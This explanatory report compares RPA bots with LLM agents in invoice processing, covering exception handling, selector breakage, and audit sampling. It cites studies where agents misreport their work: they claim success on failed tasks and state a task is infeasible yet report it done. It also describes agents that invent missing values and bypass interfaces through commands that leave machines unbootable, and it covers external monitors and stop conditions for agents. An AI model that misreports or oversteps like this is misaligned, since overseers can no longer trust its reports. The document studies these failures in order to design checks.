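*SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) draws on 55 studies to classify 36 types of exception in language-model agents, grouped under 12 parts of the system, such as the goal, the memory and the interface. Several closely resemble RPA exceptions. "UI Not Ready", where the agent clicks before a screen has loaded, is much like an application exception, and waiting usually helps. "Ambiguous Goal" resembles a business exception because somebody has to say what was meant. But the list also includes clicking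 the wrong button, stating invented facts and "Stopping Too Early", where the agent ends a task before finishing it although nothing has visibly failed. These may produce no error message for a queue to classify.

The SHIELDA system responds to an exception by choosing how to handle the failed step, whether to continue the task, and how to repair whatever the agent left behind. For example, it might retry with growing delays and then pass the problem to a person. Repair matters more for agents than for bots, because an agent that goes off course could leave a draft entry where no script would look.

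The researchers tried the system on one case, in which a coding agent planned to change a protected file and GitHub rejected the change. Retrying would have failed every time, so they traced the rejection to the faulty plan. They simulated part of the system by analysing logs by hand, and they had a clear error message from GitHub to start from. The case is therefore weak evidence of how the system would handle exceptions that raise no error.

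The retry rule needs rethinking for agents. A bot that retries a business exception will fail in the same way, which wastes only a little time. An agent may do something different on its second attempt, such as making up a missing value or changing a duplicate reference from "417" to "417-A" so that the ledger accepts it.

### Claimed success and verified success

Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks*, measured how far agents' reports of success differ from checked results. Each of their 35 tasks required an agent to install a tool that analyses software and run it on a real program. The researchers then looked for evidence that the analysis had taken place. With the model DeepSeek-V3.2, four designs of agent gave these results:

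| Agent | Claimed success | Verified success |
|---|---|---|
| RAG-Agent | 49% | 3% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 100% | 57% |
| ExecutionAgent | 50% | 57% |
| AnalysisAgent | 94% | 91% |

Some agents declared success after checking only that the tool had been installed, or after running it on a toy example. This is like reporting an invoice as posted after checking only that the ledger opened. ExecutionAgent seems to have succeeded more often than it claimed, possibly because the claimed figures are averages of three runs and the verified figures come from one.

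AnalysisAgent, the researchers' own design, had to submit evidence to a judge, a second call of the same model that could send it back to work. In a single test run, removing the judge cut verified success from 89 to 69 percent and claimed success from 97 to 77 percent, so the gap between them stayed at eight points. The judge seems to have helped the agent finish more tasks, but it did not make the agent's claims of success more trustworthy.

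These were software-analysis tasks done through typed commands, so the percentages don't apply to invoices. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) provides closer evidence, from an agent that uses screens. The agent, built on the model qwen3.7-plus, attempted 361 OSWorld desktop tasks and failed 71. It claimed success in 64 of those failures. Of the other seven, six reached the 100-step limit and a content filter stopped one. In about 9,100 calls to the model, the agent never used its action for declaring failure.

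The agent often wrote that it was in trouble. In one failed run, its reasoning included the sentence "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible", but it then reported the task done. The researchers found no evidence of deliberate deception. A company that relied on this agent to raise its own exceptions would have had an empty exception queue and 64 tasks wrongly marked as finished.

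Not every model behaves this way. GPT-5.4 made no false claims in the tests by Reintjes and colleagues, but it left nearly all the work to a person.

### When agents stop and ask

An agent could avoid many of these errors by asking a person when something is missing. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines et al., 2025) tested nine models on 90 desktop tasks that had harmful context, missing details, or contradictory or impossible goals. On average, the models showed an intention to proceed anyway in 80.8 percent of tasks and carried it out in 41.3 percent. Where details were missing, agents invented email addresses and transfer amounts. When they couldn't create an impossibly large disk partition through the graphical interface, some used typed commands instead and left the machine unable to start.

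The study used tasks refined until they reliably provoked this behaviour, so the 80.8 percent figure does not measure how often it happens in ordinary work. The models tested are also well over a year old. Prompts telling the agents to consider feasibility and context, or to pause and reflect, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

Newer models still have trouble recognising when a task is impossible. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, made 1,036 tasks impossible by removing a tool that every successful run had used. They told each model to judge first whether the task was feasible and to stop if it wasn't. GPT-5.5 carried on anyway in 23.5 percent of cases and the small model Qwen3.5-9B in 73.9 percent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed the most original tasks but still carried on with 54.6 percent of the impossible ones. Splitting the work between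 a planner and an executor cut the average rate of carrying on from 54.6 to 17.5 percent. These agents called tools directly and did not use screens.

Checking for missing information at the start of a task isn't enough when the gap appears only partway through. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed or made unclear three to five pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks, and gave agents a way to ask for them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7 percent of the database tasks when given all the information, but 39.3 percent when it had to notice what was missing and ask. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0 to 5.3 percent. Claude found 61 percent of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11 percent when it could read only the task description.

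The test is harsh, because an agent had to settle every gap to pass. Asking more isn't always better, since only 54 percent of Claude's questions on the database tasks concerned something that was missing. At those rates, an agent facing the invented day's 30 business exceptions would ask about 18 of them, guess at the other 12 and send around 15 unnecessary questions to a person who can handle only ten more items. Trinh and colleagues found that training a smaller model to ask well improved both its questions and its results, so the current figures may become outdated.

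Developers can also write rules that require an agent to ask a person. *VeriOS* (2025) describes an agent that first classifies each screen as normal or abnormal. It must act on normal screens and ask on abnormal ones. After the person answers, it can't ask again at that step, which prevents endless questions. The classification is the weak point because the agent's own model makes it.

Wang and colleagues show that an agent with other work can benefit from asking a person sooner, because it can keep working while it waits for the answer. An invoice agent could ask about Harlow's invoice, move on to the next supplier and come back later. In 864 simulated cases, a method that accounted for how tasks delay one another cost 18 to 31 percent less on average than three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that an agent can always determine whether it has found the right answer, which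 real agents tend to do badly.

### Stop conditions outside the model

Agents are poor at stopping themselves, so the company should have other software stop them. The simplest limits are on steps, time and cost. Bouzenia and colleagues allowed 120 rounds, five hours and $2 a task. Failed runs took about four times as long as successful ones, so a limit mostly cuts off runs that were going badly. A limit that is too low will also stop some runs that would have succeeded. An agent that hits a limit may have already saved something, so its invoice should go to the same list as those from crashed bots, and nobody should retry the invoice before searching the ledger.

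A company can also check whether a task is possible before the agent changes anything. Kumar and colleagues ran a separate step that could read files and inspect windows but not alter them. It rejected 20 of 27 impossible tasks and no possible ones. This step used the same model as the agent that never declared a failure, so the model was better at spotting an impossible task when that was its only job.

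For invoices, fixed rules can do much of this without a model. UiPath's queues can require certain fields and check their format, and an item that doesn't fit becomes a business exception. If the supplier number is missing, the invoice goes to a person before the agent can guess it. The same check can cover the output, for example by requiring the ledger's entry number. Because an agent could invent a number, a script should look it up in the ledger, compare the entry with the portal and only then mark the item successful. The agent shouldn't have permission to set that status.

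Other systems watch the agent while it works. The one built by Kumar and colleagues gives every step a score *S* based on six signs of trouble, such as phrases like "not working", long outputs and screens the agent has already visited. It keeps a running total *W*:

*W* = max(0, previous *W* + *S* − 0.5)

Suppose the scores are 1.2, −0.3, 1.5 and 1.0. The total rises to 0.7, falls back to 0, then rises to 1.0 and 1.5. With a threshold of 1.4, the alarm sounds at the fourth step. The effect of one odd step on the total soon fades, but several in a row add up. The researchers set the threshold using successful runs, so that the alarm would rarely interrupt an agent that was doing well.

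The alarm caught 42 percent of failures, typically 31 steps before the run ended, and interrupted 6.6 percent of successful runs. An alarm based only on how much text the agent produced caught 34 percent under the same limit on false alarms. Passing flagged runs to a stronger model raised the number of tasks fully solved from 290 to 305.

That is useful when a fifth of tasks fail, but it would work badly for the invented company. If the same rates applied, the alarm would interrupt about 62 of the 944 correct invoices each day, too many for one person to clear, and would catch two or three of the six silent errors. It would probably catch fewer, because Kumar and colleagues found it weak on failures that happen quickly and quietly. An agent can enter an invoice under the wrong supplier without showing any sign of being stuck.

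*LEASH* (2026) describes a system that responds to an alarm by handing the struggling agent's task to a stronger one. In one example, the weaker agent was making no progress with a presentation program's menus. The stronger agent took over at step 11, wrote a script that edited the file directly and finished the task. That worked well for a presentation, but in a ledger a similar workaround could bypass the checks built into the entry screen. The company should therefore limit the stronger agent to the same screens and permissions, and send the invoice to a person if that agent gets stuck too.

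## What happens when the screen changes

When a ledger update stops a bot on 400 invoices, the company gets a backlog that everyone can see. A changed screen can also leave the bot running and typing values into the wrong fields without raising an alarm. The outcome depends largely on how the bot finds each field.

### Ways to find a field

Suppose the ledger runs in a web browser, and the box for the gross amount has the identifier `gross_amount`, which users never see. The bot's builder can write this selector:

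`input[id="gross_amount"]`

The bot then looks for an input box with exactly that identifier. The ledger's maker can move the box, recolour it or change the words beside it without affecting the bot, but changing one letter of the identifier will stop it. *Why Do Record/Replay Tests of Web Applications Break?* (Hammoudi, 2016) describes a case from the website software PHPFusion, in which a script could no longer find a box after developers changed "user_name" to "AdminUsername".

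Some boxes have no identifier, or get a new one every time the page loads. The builder can then identify the box by its position on the page, such as "the third input box in the form", or have the bot find the words "Gross amount" and use the box beside them. If the bot receives only a picture of the screen, as often happens when the ledger runs on a remote machine, it can search the picture for a match to a stored image of the box or click at a fixed point.

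| How the bot finds the box | Change that stops the bot | Change that can send it to the wrong box |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The maker renames the identifier | Two boxes have the same identifier |
| Place in the page's structure | The maker removes part of the form | A new box pushes the others down |
| Nearby label | The maker rewords the label | The same label appears twice |
| Stored image | New colours, fonts or scaling | Another box looks the same |
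| Fixed point on the screen | Almost nothing | Anything that moves the box |

Clicking a fixed point on the screen is the riskiest choice, because the click lands on something even if the target has moved. But a bot can handle moving fields if its builder expects them to move. The UiPath bot tested by Průcha and colleagues completed all ten runs of the web form exercise with moving fields.

### Breaks that raise no alarm

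Hammoudi explains how a script can pick the wrong item and keep running. A car registration form has a box for the driver's name, a tick box, and buttons for "Male" and "Female". The script selects the third item, "Male". If a developer removes the name box, everything moves up one place and the script selects "Female". It later stops only because another step waits for a missing-name warning that no longer appears. Without that step, it could have submitted the wrong answer.

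A ledger's entry checks would catch some of these mistakes, such as swapped net and gross amounts. But suppose the bot finds boxes by their order on the page, and an update swaps the boxes for the invoice date and the delivery date. The bot then enters each date in the wrong box, and every check passes because both boxes accept dates and either date can be the earlier one.

A field's meaning can also change while the screen stays the same. Suppose the ledger's "Amount" box has always held the gross amount. After an update, the box is meant for the net amount, and the ledger adds 20 percent tax. The bot still enters the gross amount, £1,284.50, for Harlow Paper, and the ledger records £1,541.40 owed. Every selector still works, and if the bot reads the box back, it finds the value it typed.

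### What breaks scripts, and how often

The best measurements come from web testing, where programmers write scripts that click through a website to check that it works. These scripts find buttons and boxes much as bots do, although programmers usually call the selectors "locators".

Hammoudi took eight open-source web applications, including an address book and a system for managing a company's customers. She recorded scripts for the earliest version of each, ran them on the next version, noted what broke, repaired it and moved on. Over 453 versions she counted 1,065 breakages:

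| Cause | Share of breakages |
|---|---|
| Identifier or other attribute not found | 44.5% |
| Place in the page's structure changed | 23.2% |
| Visible text not found | 5.9% |
| Problem with a value, such as a deleted menu option or a new compulsory field | 15.2% |
| Pop-up added or removed | 5.0% |
| Page reloaded when it hadn't before, or the reverse | 3.6% |
| Login session became longer or shorter | 2.6% |

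The first three rows are locator problems, and together they make up 73.6 percent. Two recent papers give very similar figures for different things. *Autonomous Intelligent Agents for Natural-Language-Driven Web Execution with Integrated Security Assurance* (Pasupuleti, Bayyavarapu and Tyagi, 2026) says that Hammoudi and her co-authors analysed maintenance logs and found that locators took up 74 percent of the effort. But Hammoudi counted breakages, not hours, and she warned that her counts might not correspond to how hard each kind was to repair. For example, deciding what belongs in a new compulsory field may take much longer than replacing an identifier.

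*Beyond LLM-Based Test Automation* (Joseph, 2026) says that locators caused up to 73 percent of failures in industrial test suites, citing a 2019 article by "Hamcrest et al." Hamcrest is also the name of a software-testing library, so the reference may be a mistake. If the number comes from Hammoudi, "industrial" is also wrong, because she used open-source applications and wrote the scripts herself.

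Her figures have other limits. One line of a script could count as three breakages if it contained three faults. She also counted scripts that stopped working, so a script that used the wrong box but still reached the end might not appear. The 73.6 percent is therefore a share of noticed breakages and is little evidence about silent errors.

The total works out at about 2.4 breakages per version, for applications that ended up with around 45 scripts each. That is manageable if somebody repairs the scripts after every release, but scripts left alone for longer do much worse. In *Who's to Blame?*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) built scripts from tasks that people had recorded on 120 popular websites in mid-2023, and when they ran them in late 2024, all 120 failed.

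The researchers repaired every script until it passed at least twice. About six months later, they ran all 120 again, and 98 (81.7 percent) failed. The main cause in 50 of those failures was an incidental change to the page, often a side effect of unrelated work. In another 24 it was a poorly chosen locator, and in 12 it was a change to the workflow.

An office bot probably won't break this often. The researchers chose the longest task on each site, which gave each script more chances to fail, and large shopping and travel sites change more often than most ledgers. A supplier's portal may change more often than a ledger, though, and the company can't control when.

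### Release notices and a known record

A company that runs its own copy of the ledger software can usually decide when to install an update, so it can try the bot on a test copy first. If the vendor runs the software as a website, the company may get only the date of the update and some release notes.

Users never see renamed identifiers, so release notes usually don't mention them. Incidental changes like those that broke 50 scripts in the website study are therefore unlikely to appear there. But a software maker has good reason to announce that "Amount" now means the net amount, because users need to know. Selectors can't detect changes in meaning like this, so somebody who understands the bot's work should check the notes for them.

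The company can also test the bot on a known record before the day's work. It could make up an invoice from a test supplier with a different value in every field: £1,111.10 net, £222.22 tax, £1,333.32 gross, an invoice date of 3 March and a delivery date of 5 March. The bot enters the invoice, and a script compares the saved record with the expected one. Because the two dates differ, the comparison will show if the bot has swapped them.

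The script should read the saved record from an export or the database, because reading it through the bot's own selectors would repeat any mistake they made. It should also check what the ledger calculates from the entry. In the example where "Amount" changed its meaning, the saved value would look right, but the amount owed to the test supplier would be too high.

The made-up invoice mustn't reach the real accounts, so the bot needs to enter it in a test company within the ledger or save it as a draft that somebody deletes. One test invoice may not be enough. If invoices in euros go through an extra screen, for example, the company also needs a test invoice in euros. A test at 8 am won't catch a change made by an update at noon, but a bot can repeat the test every hour, and each run takes only a few seconds.

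All this assumes the company can create a record. It usually can't do that on a supplier's portal, but the bot can reopen an old invoice there and check that it still reads the same values. This works only if the old invoice stays available and unchanged.

### Checking that new data look like old data

Some pages change constantly, so there is no fixed record to test against. Researchers had this problem in the 1990s with "wrappers", small programs that extract data from web pages. Kushmerick (1999), in *Regression Testing for Wrapper Maintenance*, pointed out that comparing today's output with yesterday's doesn't work when both the layout and the data may have changed. His program, RAPTURE, measured how similar the new output was to the expected output. On 27 websites, it did substantially better than a direct comparison.

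Suppose a bot reads invoice amounts from a portal, and every past amount has contained only digits and one decimal point. After a redesign, the selector picks up the date instead and returns "14/11/2026". A simple character check will catch this error on the first invoice.

It is harder to notice that the bot has started reading net amounts instead of gross, because they look the same. With 20 percent tax, the average would fall by a sixth. The invented company's 950 invoices average £1,250, so the new average would be about £208 lower. Suppose that individual invoices also have a standard deviation of £1,250. The average of *n* invoices then varies by chance with a standard error of

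£1,250 ÷ √*n*

For 50 invoices that is about £177, so a fall of £208 could easily be chance. For all 950 it is about £41, a fifth of the fall, so the check should find the fault by the end of the day. If only Harlow Paper's invoices were affected, the overall average would probably change too little to notice.

Lerman et al. (2003), in *Wrapper Maintenance*, tested a check of this general kind for a year. Their program learned from correct examples what the data normally looked like, then monitored 27 wrappers (programs that extract data from websites). It detected 35 of the 37 changes that had broken or altered the extraction. Its precision was 0.73, which implies about 48 alarms, 13 of them false. About one false alarm a month across 27 websites seems acceptable for finding nearly every change.

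Their program could also repair a wrapper by searching the new page for data that resembled the old data. On ten websites, about 90 percent of the data it extracted was correct, but it missed about 20 percent of what it should have found. That might be good enough for a list of films, but not for invoices. The detection program is much more useful to the company than the repair program, because an alarm only has to prompt someone to check the page.

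These checks work equally well on data from an agent, since they examine only the output. They are better at finding a sudden change that affects everything than at finding an agent's occasional mistake. If an agent misreads one Harlow invoice in 20, the average will barely change.

### Fallback selectors

A builder can give the bot several locators, or ways to find the same box. Leotta, Stocco and colleagues (2015), in *Using Multi-Locators to Increase the Robustness of Web Test Cases*, combined several kinds of locator and tested the combination on six web applications that each had a later release. About 30 percent fewer locators broke than with the most robust single kind, and the scripts took at most 2 to 3 percent longer to run.

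Joseph's system tries up to ten ways of identifying an element, in order. It starts with the element's role and name, such as a button called "Close", and attributes that developers add for testing. It uses visible text only as a last resort, because text changes with the language and with every redesign.

Fallbacks like these keep a bot from stopping, but they can't prevent a wrong choice that the bot treats as a success. The mammogram bot in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* had four methods for saving a report and moved to the next only when one failed. Its wrong downloads came from the first method, which sometimes picked the wrong frame. When that method returns the wrong document without an error, the other three never run.

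Requiring two selectors to agree is safer for a ledger. The bot might look for the box with the identifier `gross_amount` and also check that the label beside it is "Gross amount". If an update moves the label to a different box, the bot stops. It will stop more often than a bot with fallbacks, sometimes over a harmless change of wording, but those stops do little harm compared with a day of wrong entries.

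### Scripts that repair themselves

Some tools go further and choose a new selector when the old one fails. *Adaptive Automation* (Mathur, Miles and Du, 2015) proposed looking for the closest match. If a script can't find a list called "CitiesDropDown", it might use one called "CitiesList". The tool reports the substitution, and a person accepts or rejects it after the run.

The closest name isn't always the right one. One suggested measure of closeness is edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one name into another. Suppose the ledger's maker renames `gross_amount` as `invoice_total`, and the form also has a box called `net_amount`. Turning `gross_amount` into `net_amount` takes five changes, compared with at least nine for `invoice_total`, so the tool would choose the net amount.

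Mathur and colleagues also describe a test script that creates accounts for new employees. The script fails to answer a required question about gender that has been added to the account form. Their prototype detects that something is missing, uses rules and similar fields elsewhere to choose how to recover, and lets the remaining tests continue. This helps in testing, where the employees are fictitious. In a real personnel system, the same recovery could put an invented fact in somebody's record, and a review after the run might come too late.

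Joseph demonstrated self-repair by inserting a selector that matched nothing. The system detected the failure, searched the page again and found a working replacement in under a second. The demonstration covered a single fault of the easiest kind, in which the old selector found nothing. It didn't measure how often such a system would choose the wrong box when several similar ones are available.

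### Agents on altered screens

If a label changes from "Gross amount" to "Total including tax", an agent will probably carry on correctly, while a bot that relies on the label will stop. But direct comparisons between bots and agents have barely tested this. In the moving-form exercise, the agent found the right fields until its software froze before it could finish. In the mammogram study, the website's layout stayed the same, and the researchers say they couldn't properly assess whether the agent was more adaptable.

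UI-CUBE, UiPath's benchmark, tests a simpler kind of change by running the same tasks at three screen resolutions. Cristescu and colleagues report these success rates on 136 simple tasks, such as choosing a date or filling in a form:

| Agent | 1024 × 768 | Full HD | 4K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use 4.0 | 89.0% | 73.5% | 37.5% |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | 91.2% | 84.6% | 35.3% |
| UiPath's agent with GPT-5 | 94.1% | 91.2% | 69.1% |

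UiPath sells both bots and agents, and its own agent ranked first, which is a reason to treat the ranking with caution. Code checked the final state of each application, which leaves less room for favourable judging, but UiPath still chose the tasks. The models are all old by late-2026 standards. The general pattern is still useful: all three agents did worse as the resolution increased, mostly because they clicked in slightly the wrong place. A bot that uses identifiers wouldn't be affected. The company can avoid most of this problem by running its agent on a virtual screen of fixed, modest size.

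Two other failures in UI-CUBE are harder to avoid. Agents often got stuck when the usual route through a program was unavailable, because they had no reliable way to explore without risking an action they couldn't undo. They also sometimes invented plausible values for fields that should have stayed empty, or "corrected" values they were supposed to copy. If an update added an optional box to the ledger's form, an agent could fill it with an invented value.

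Newer models still have trouble with altered interfaces. In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents on 207 web and phone tasks, with and without 42 kinds of disturbance. One agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and the other six used GPT-5.5. An agent passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of three attempts. The disturbances lowered every agent's score, by between 13.8 and 78.6 percent of its original score. The 78.6 percent figure is imprecise because it represents a fall from about 14 phone tasks passed to three.

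| Kind of disturbance | Average fall in success |
|---|---|
| Delays and interruptions | 35.3% |
| Misleading, ambiguous or contradictory content | 26.7% |
| Controls that respond unexpectedly | 23.1% |
| Changes in appearance or visibility | 16.0% |

Changes in appearance did the least damage, which fits the idea that agents cope with a redesign better than bots do. Misleading or ambiguous content did more damage, and renaming a ledger field can easily make it ambiguous. If "Gross amount" becomes "Amount", the agent has to guess whether the amount is gross or net.

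The disturbances also made agents act less safely. The Claude agent avoided unsafe actions in 78.6 percent of runs, down from 98.6 percent. The company would get worse results than these scores, because it can't give an agent three attempts at an invoice and keep the best one.

According to *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026), tests of this kind have concentrated on artificial or temporary changes, such as pop-ups and zoomed screens. An update to ledger software, however, is permanent, so an agent that misunderstands a new label may repeat the mistake on many invoices.

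### Weighing repairs against wrong guesses

Whether an agent's flexibility is worth the risk depends heavily on how quickly the company notices a wrong guess. Suppose a stopped bot costs £500 in repairs and delays, and finding and reversing a wrong ledger entry costs £20. If an agent misunderstands a changed field and posts 950 wrong invoices before anyone notices, correcting them costs £19,000. The agent is cheaper than the bot only if it misunderstands fewer than about 2.6 percent of such changes (£500 ÷ £19,000).

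If a check finds the mistake after 50 invoices, the damage is only £1,000, and the agent is cheaper as long as it understands more than half of the changes. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the agent's higher running costs. Even so, a company should probably improve its checks before it relies on an agent to handle updates, because how soon somebody notices a mistake can determine whether the agent saves money or causes large losses.

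A company can also let the agent find a field that has moved without letting it interpret one that has been renamed. *UFO²* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Windows agent that reads the names of buttons and boxes from the operating system as well as looking at screenshots. Ordinary software can read the same names and compare them with an approved list before the agent starts. If "Gross amount" is missing and "Amount" is new, the software stops the work so that a person can decide what the new label means. The company keeps most of the benefit of using an agent, because the agent can still handle changes in the layout, colours or order of fields.

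### Having a model write or repair the script

A company can also have a language model write a script, then run the script without the model. The model's cost and its variation from run to run are then mostly confined to writing the script, and a person can read the script before it runs on real records. *ProAgent* (2023) was an early attempt to have a model both build the workflow and help run it.

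The scripts still need careful testing. Pasupuleti and colleagues had a model write scripts for 176 scenarios in four web applications, and about 55 percent succeeded at first. Many of the model's selectors were too vague, such as one that matched every "submit" button on the page. The researchers added nearby headings and labels to the selectors, replaced many clicks with direct web addresses, and made the scripts wait for slow pages. These and other changes raised the success rate to 93 percent.

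However, they counted a script as successful if at least 80 percent of its steps worked. When they required every step to work, the figure was 71 percent. The stricter figure is the relevant one for a ledger, because an invoice with four of its five fields filled in is still wrong. Their results also varied by 15 percent between runs of identical scripts. This was mainly because of network delays and start-up times, so removing the model from the daily work doesn't remove all the variation.

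Models are better at repairing existing scripts. In the study of 120 websites, Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 the 98 scripts that had broken for a second time, each with the error message, the line that had failed and a screenshot with the page's elements marked. The model could suggest up to five fixes per script, and it repaired 81 scripts (82.7 percent). It fixed 46 of the 50 that had broken because of incidental page changes, but none of the few that had failed because of timing, pop-ups or duplicate elements.

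A repair counted as successful if any of the five suggestions got the script past the step where it had failed. A selector that wrongly picks the net amount box would also get an invoice bot past that step. The 82.7 percent therefore measures how often the model can get a script running again. That is valuable, but a company also needs to know that the script is using the right box.

*Get Experience from Practice* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording a successful run by a person or an agent and reusing it at two levels of detail. If the screen closely matches the recording, the system repeats the exact clicks and keystrokes. If the screen has changed, the system gives a model only the general procedure and lets it work out the clicks. The system also uses the recording to create check functions, which test, for example, whether the right page is open and whether a value is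 within its limits.

This division is sensible, but it can fail when a field's meaning changes and the screen looks the same. If "Amount" changes from gross to net, for example, the system will choose exact replay and enter the wrong amount. A check function from the old recording will probably pass the wrong amount too, because it would reflect the old meaning.

For the invented company, a cautious way to use a model for repairs would be:

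1. The bot can't find `gross_amount`, so it stops, and the company pauses the queue.
2. A model receives the script, the error and a screenshot, and suggests a new selector.
3. The repaired bot enters the known invoice in the test company, and a separate script checks the saved record.
4. A developer looks at the changed line and the screen, then approves or rejects the repair.
5. The bot returns to the real invoices and runs the approved script without the model.

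The developer reviews one changed line, whereas an agent working directly on the invoices could make a fresh decision about the field 950 times a day. But if the developer approves a wrong selector, the bot will repeat the mistake on every invoice, so the test in step 3 matters more than the model's confidence in its own repair.

The procedure also starts only when the bot stops. If an update swaps the two date boxes and the bot keeps running, nobody will ask the model for a repair. The company therefore still needs to run the known invoice every morning, even when nothing seems to have changed.

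## How much output to sample, and when one test is enough

A known invoice entered every morning can show whether a bot still finds the right boxes, but not how many of the day's real invoices went wrong. A company can estimate that number by picking completed invoices at random and comparing each ledger entry with the original document.

### The chance of finding an error

Suppose the company samples 5 percent of the 950 invoices reported complete on the invented day, or 48 invoices. If a fraction *p* of all invoices are wrong, the chance that one randomly chosen invoice is right is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* in the sample are right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that the sample includes at least one error is therefore

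1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With six errors in 950 invoices, the formula gives a 26 percent chance of finding at least one. The exact figure is 27 percent, because the batch is finite and each correct invoice drawn makes the next one slightly more likely to be wrong. The checker would find nothing on nearly three days in four. Raising the chance to 95 percent would take a sample of about 370 invoices, or 39 percent of the batch.

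These figures assume that the checker recognises every error, which is optimistic. They also assume that the company draws the sample from the bot's list of completed invoices and looks each one up in the ledger. A sample drawn from the ledger instead can't include the invoice that never posted. A duplicate entry also looks correct on its own, so a checker who only compares single entries with their invoices can find just three of the six errors: the wrong amount, the wrong supplier and the wrong cost code. The chance of catching at least one of those is 14 percent.

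A small daily sample is much better for measuring the error rate than for correcting the ledger. A 5 percent sample finds 5 percent of the errors on average, so nearly all of them stay in the accounts. But if the bot keeps making six errors a day, ten days of sampling have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one.

### What a clean sample shows

If all 48 invoices turn out to be right, errors could still be fairly common. To find the highest plausible error rate, the company can ask which *p* would produce a clean sample only 5 percent of the time:

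(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p*, the 95 percent upper bound, is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. For 48 clean invoices the bound is about 6 percent, so that day's batch could still contain more than 50 errors.

The bound rises if the checker finds errors:

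| Errors found | Upper bound | Upper bound after 480 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 0.6% |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 1.0% |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 1.3% |

The size of the sample matters much more than its share of the batch. Five percent of 100,000 invoices is 5,000, and if all of those are right, the error rate is probably below 0.06 percent. The same share of 100 invoices is only five, which is too few to prove almost anything. A company should therefore base its sample size on the error rate it can tolerate. To show that the rate is probably below 0.1 percent, it needs to check 3,000 invoices and find no errors, which would take about three months at 48 a day.

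The sample also has to be random. If the checker always takes the first 48 invoices of the morning, the sample will miss a fault that starts with a noon update.

### Checking the likely mistakes first

Reconciliation compares every invoice and finds five of the six errors, so a company that reconciles daily gains little by sampling for those five. The company still needs a way to find the sixth error, a wrong cost code, and a random sample of 48 invoices has only a 5 percent chance of including the invoice that has it. The checker could look only at cost codes, which would take less time per invoice and allow a larger sample.

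If the company can't reconcile the two systems, it can concentrate its checks on the invoices most likely to be wrong. On the invented day, both duplicates were among the 15 invoices that the bot completed on retry. Suppose the checker examines all 15, searching the ledger for second entries, and uses the other 33 checks on a random sample of the remaining 935 invoices. The checker is certain to find both duplicates and has a 13 percent chance of finding at least one of the other four errors. This method finds 2.1 errors on average, compared with 0.3 for a purely random sample of the same size.

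The company then has to calculate the error rate for each group separately. Applying the combined rate of two errors in 48 checks to the whole batch would give an estimate of about 40 errors, which is far too high because the checker deliberately looked where errors were common. The random checks also have to continue, since nobody can predict every kind of mistake.

When large mistakes matter more than small ones, the company can weight the sample by value. It treats the ledger's £1,187,539 of invoices as a line of single pounds, picks a random pound among the first 24,740 and every 24,740th pound after that, and checks the invoices those pounds belong to. The Harlow Paper invoice has about a 5 percent chance of selection, and a £12,370 invoice has a 50 percent chance. Any entry above £24,740 is certain to be selected, so the company would check the Harlow invoice if a misread decimal point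 had turned it into £128,450.

The method is poor at finding amounts that are too low. If the bot enters a £12,845 invoice as £128.45, the entry has only a 0.5 percent chance of selection. An understatement can also exceed the amount recorded, which an overstatement usually can't, as the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), notes in its standard on auditing companies' financial controls, *AS 2201* (2007).

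A company could also have a second model check all 950 invoices. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the UK audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), is about AI tools that auditors use in their own work. It cautions that a tool may cover every item but give weaker evidence about each one. If the second model caught half the errors, it would find three a day, ten times as many as the random sample. If it also raised false alarms on 2 percent of correct invoices, somebody would have to review 19 correct invoices a day.

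### Tightening and relaxing the checks

Factories use samples to decide whether to accept a delivery of parts, a method called acceptance sampling. The buyer chooses a sample size and a maximum number of defects, and rejects the whole delivery if the sample contains more. A company can sample a day's invoices the same way and, if the sample fails, hold the payments until somebody has checked the rest.

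Here are two possible rules, with the chance that each would accept the batch:

| True error rate | Check 48, allow no errors | Check 150, allow one error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 79% | 83% |
| 2% | 38% | 20% |
| 5% | 9% | 0.4% |

The rule with the larger sample accepts more of the good batches and fewer of the bad ones. Neither rule is very useful for distinguishing an error rate of 0.1 percent from 0.5 percent. They are more useful for catching days when the error rate is unusually high, such as the day after a ledger update.

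The company can also adjust the sample size based on results. The FRC similarly accepts that audit staff may need to review a tool's output less extensively if the tool consistently does well in testing and they know how to use it. Where staff write their own prompts, central testing gives less confidence, so they may need to review more.

Suppose the company halves its sample after ten clean days in a row. A bot that makes one error a day has a 60 percent chance of passing this test in any given ten days, and a bot that makes six has only a 4 percent chance. But the test is repeated throughout the year, and over 250 working days the worse bot has a better than 90 percent chance of producing ten clean days in a row at some point. The rule should therefore restore the full sample as soon as the checker finds an error, and never let the sample fall to zero.

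### Why auditors can test a program once

Auditors call a check that prevents or catches errors a "control", and they test automated controls differently from manual ones. To test the rule that makes the ledger reject a second entry with the same portal reference, an auditor can enter a duplicate in a test copy. If the ledger rejects it, the same code should reject the next duplicate too. If a clerk compares the references by hand, one success shows much less, because the clerk may be more careful on some days than others. The auditor therefore has to sample the clerk's work over a longer period.

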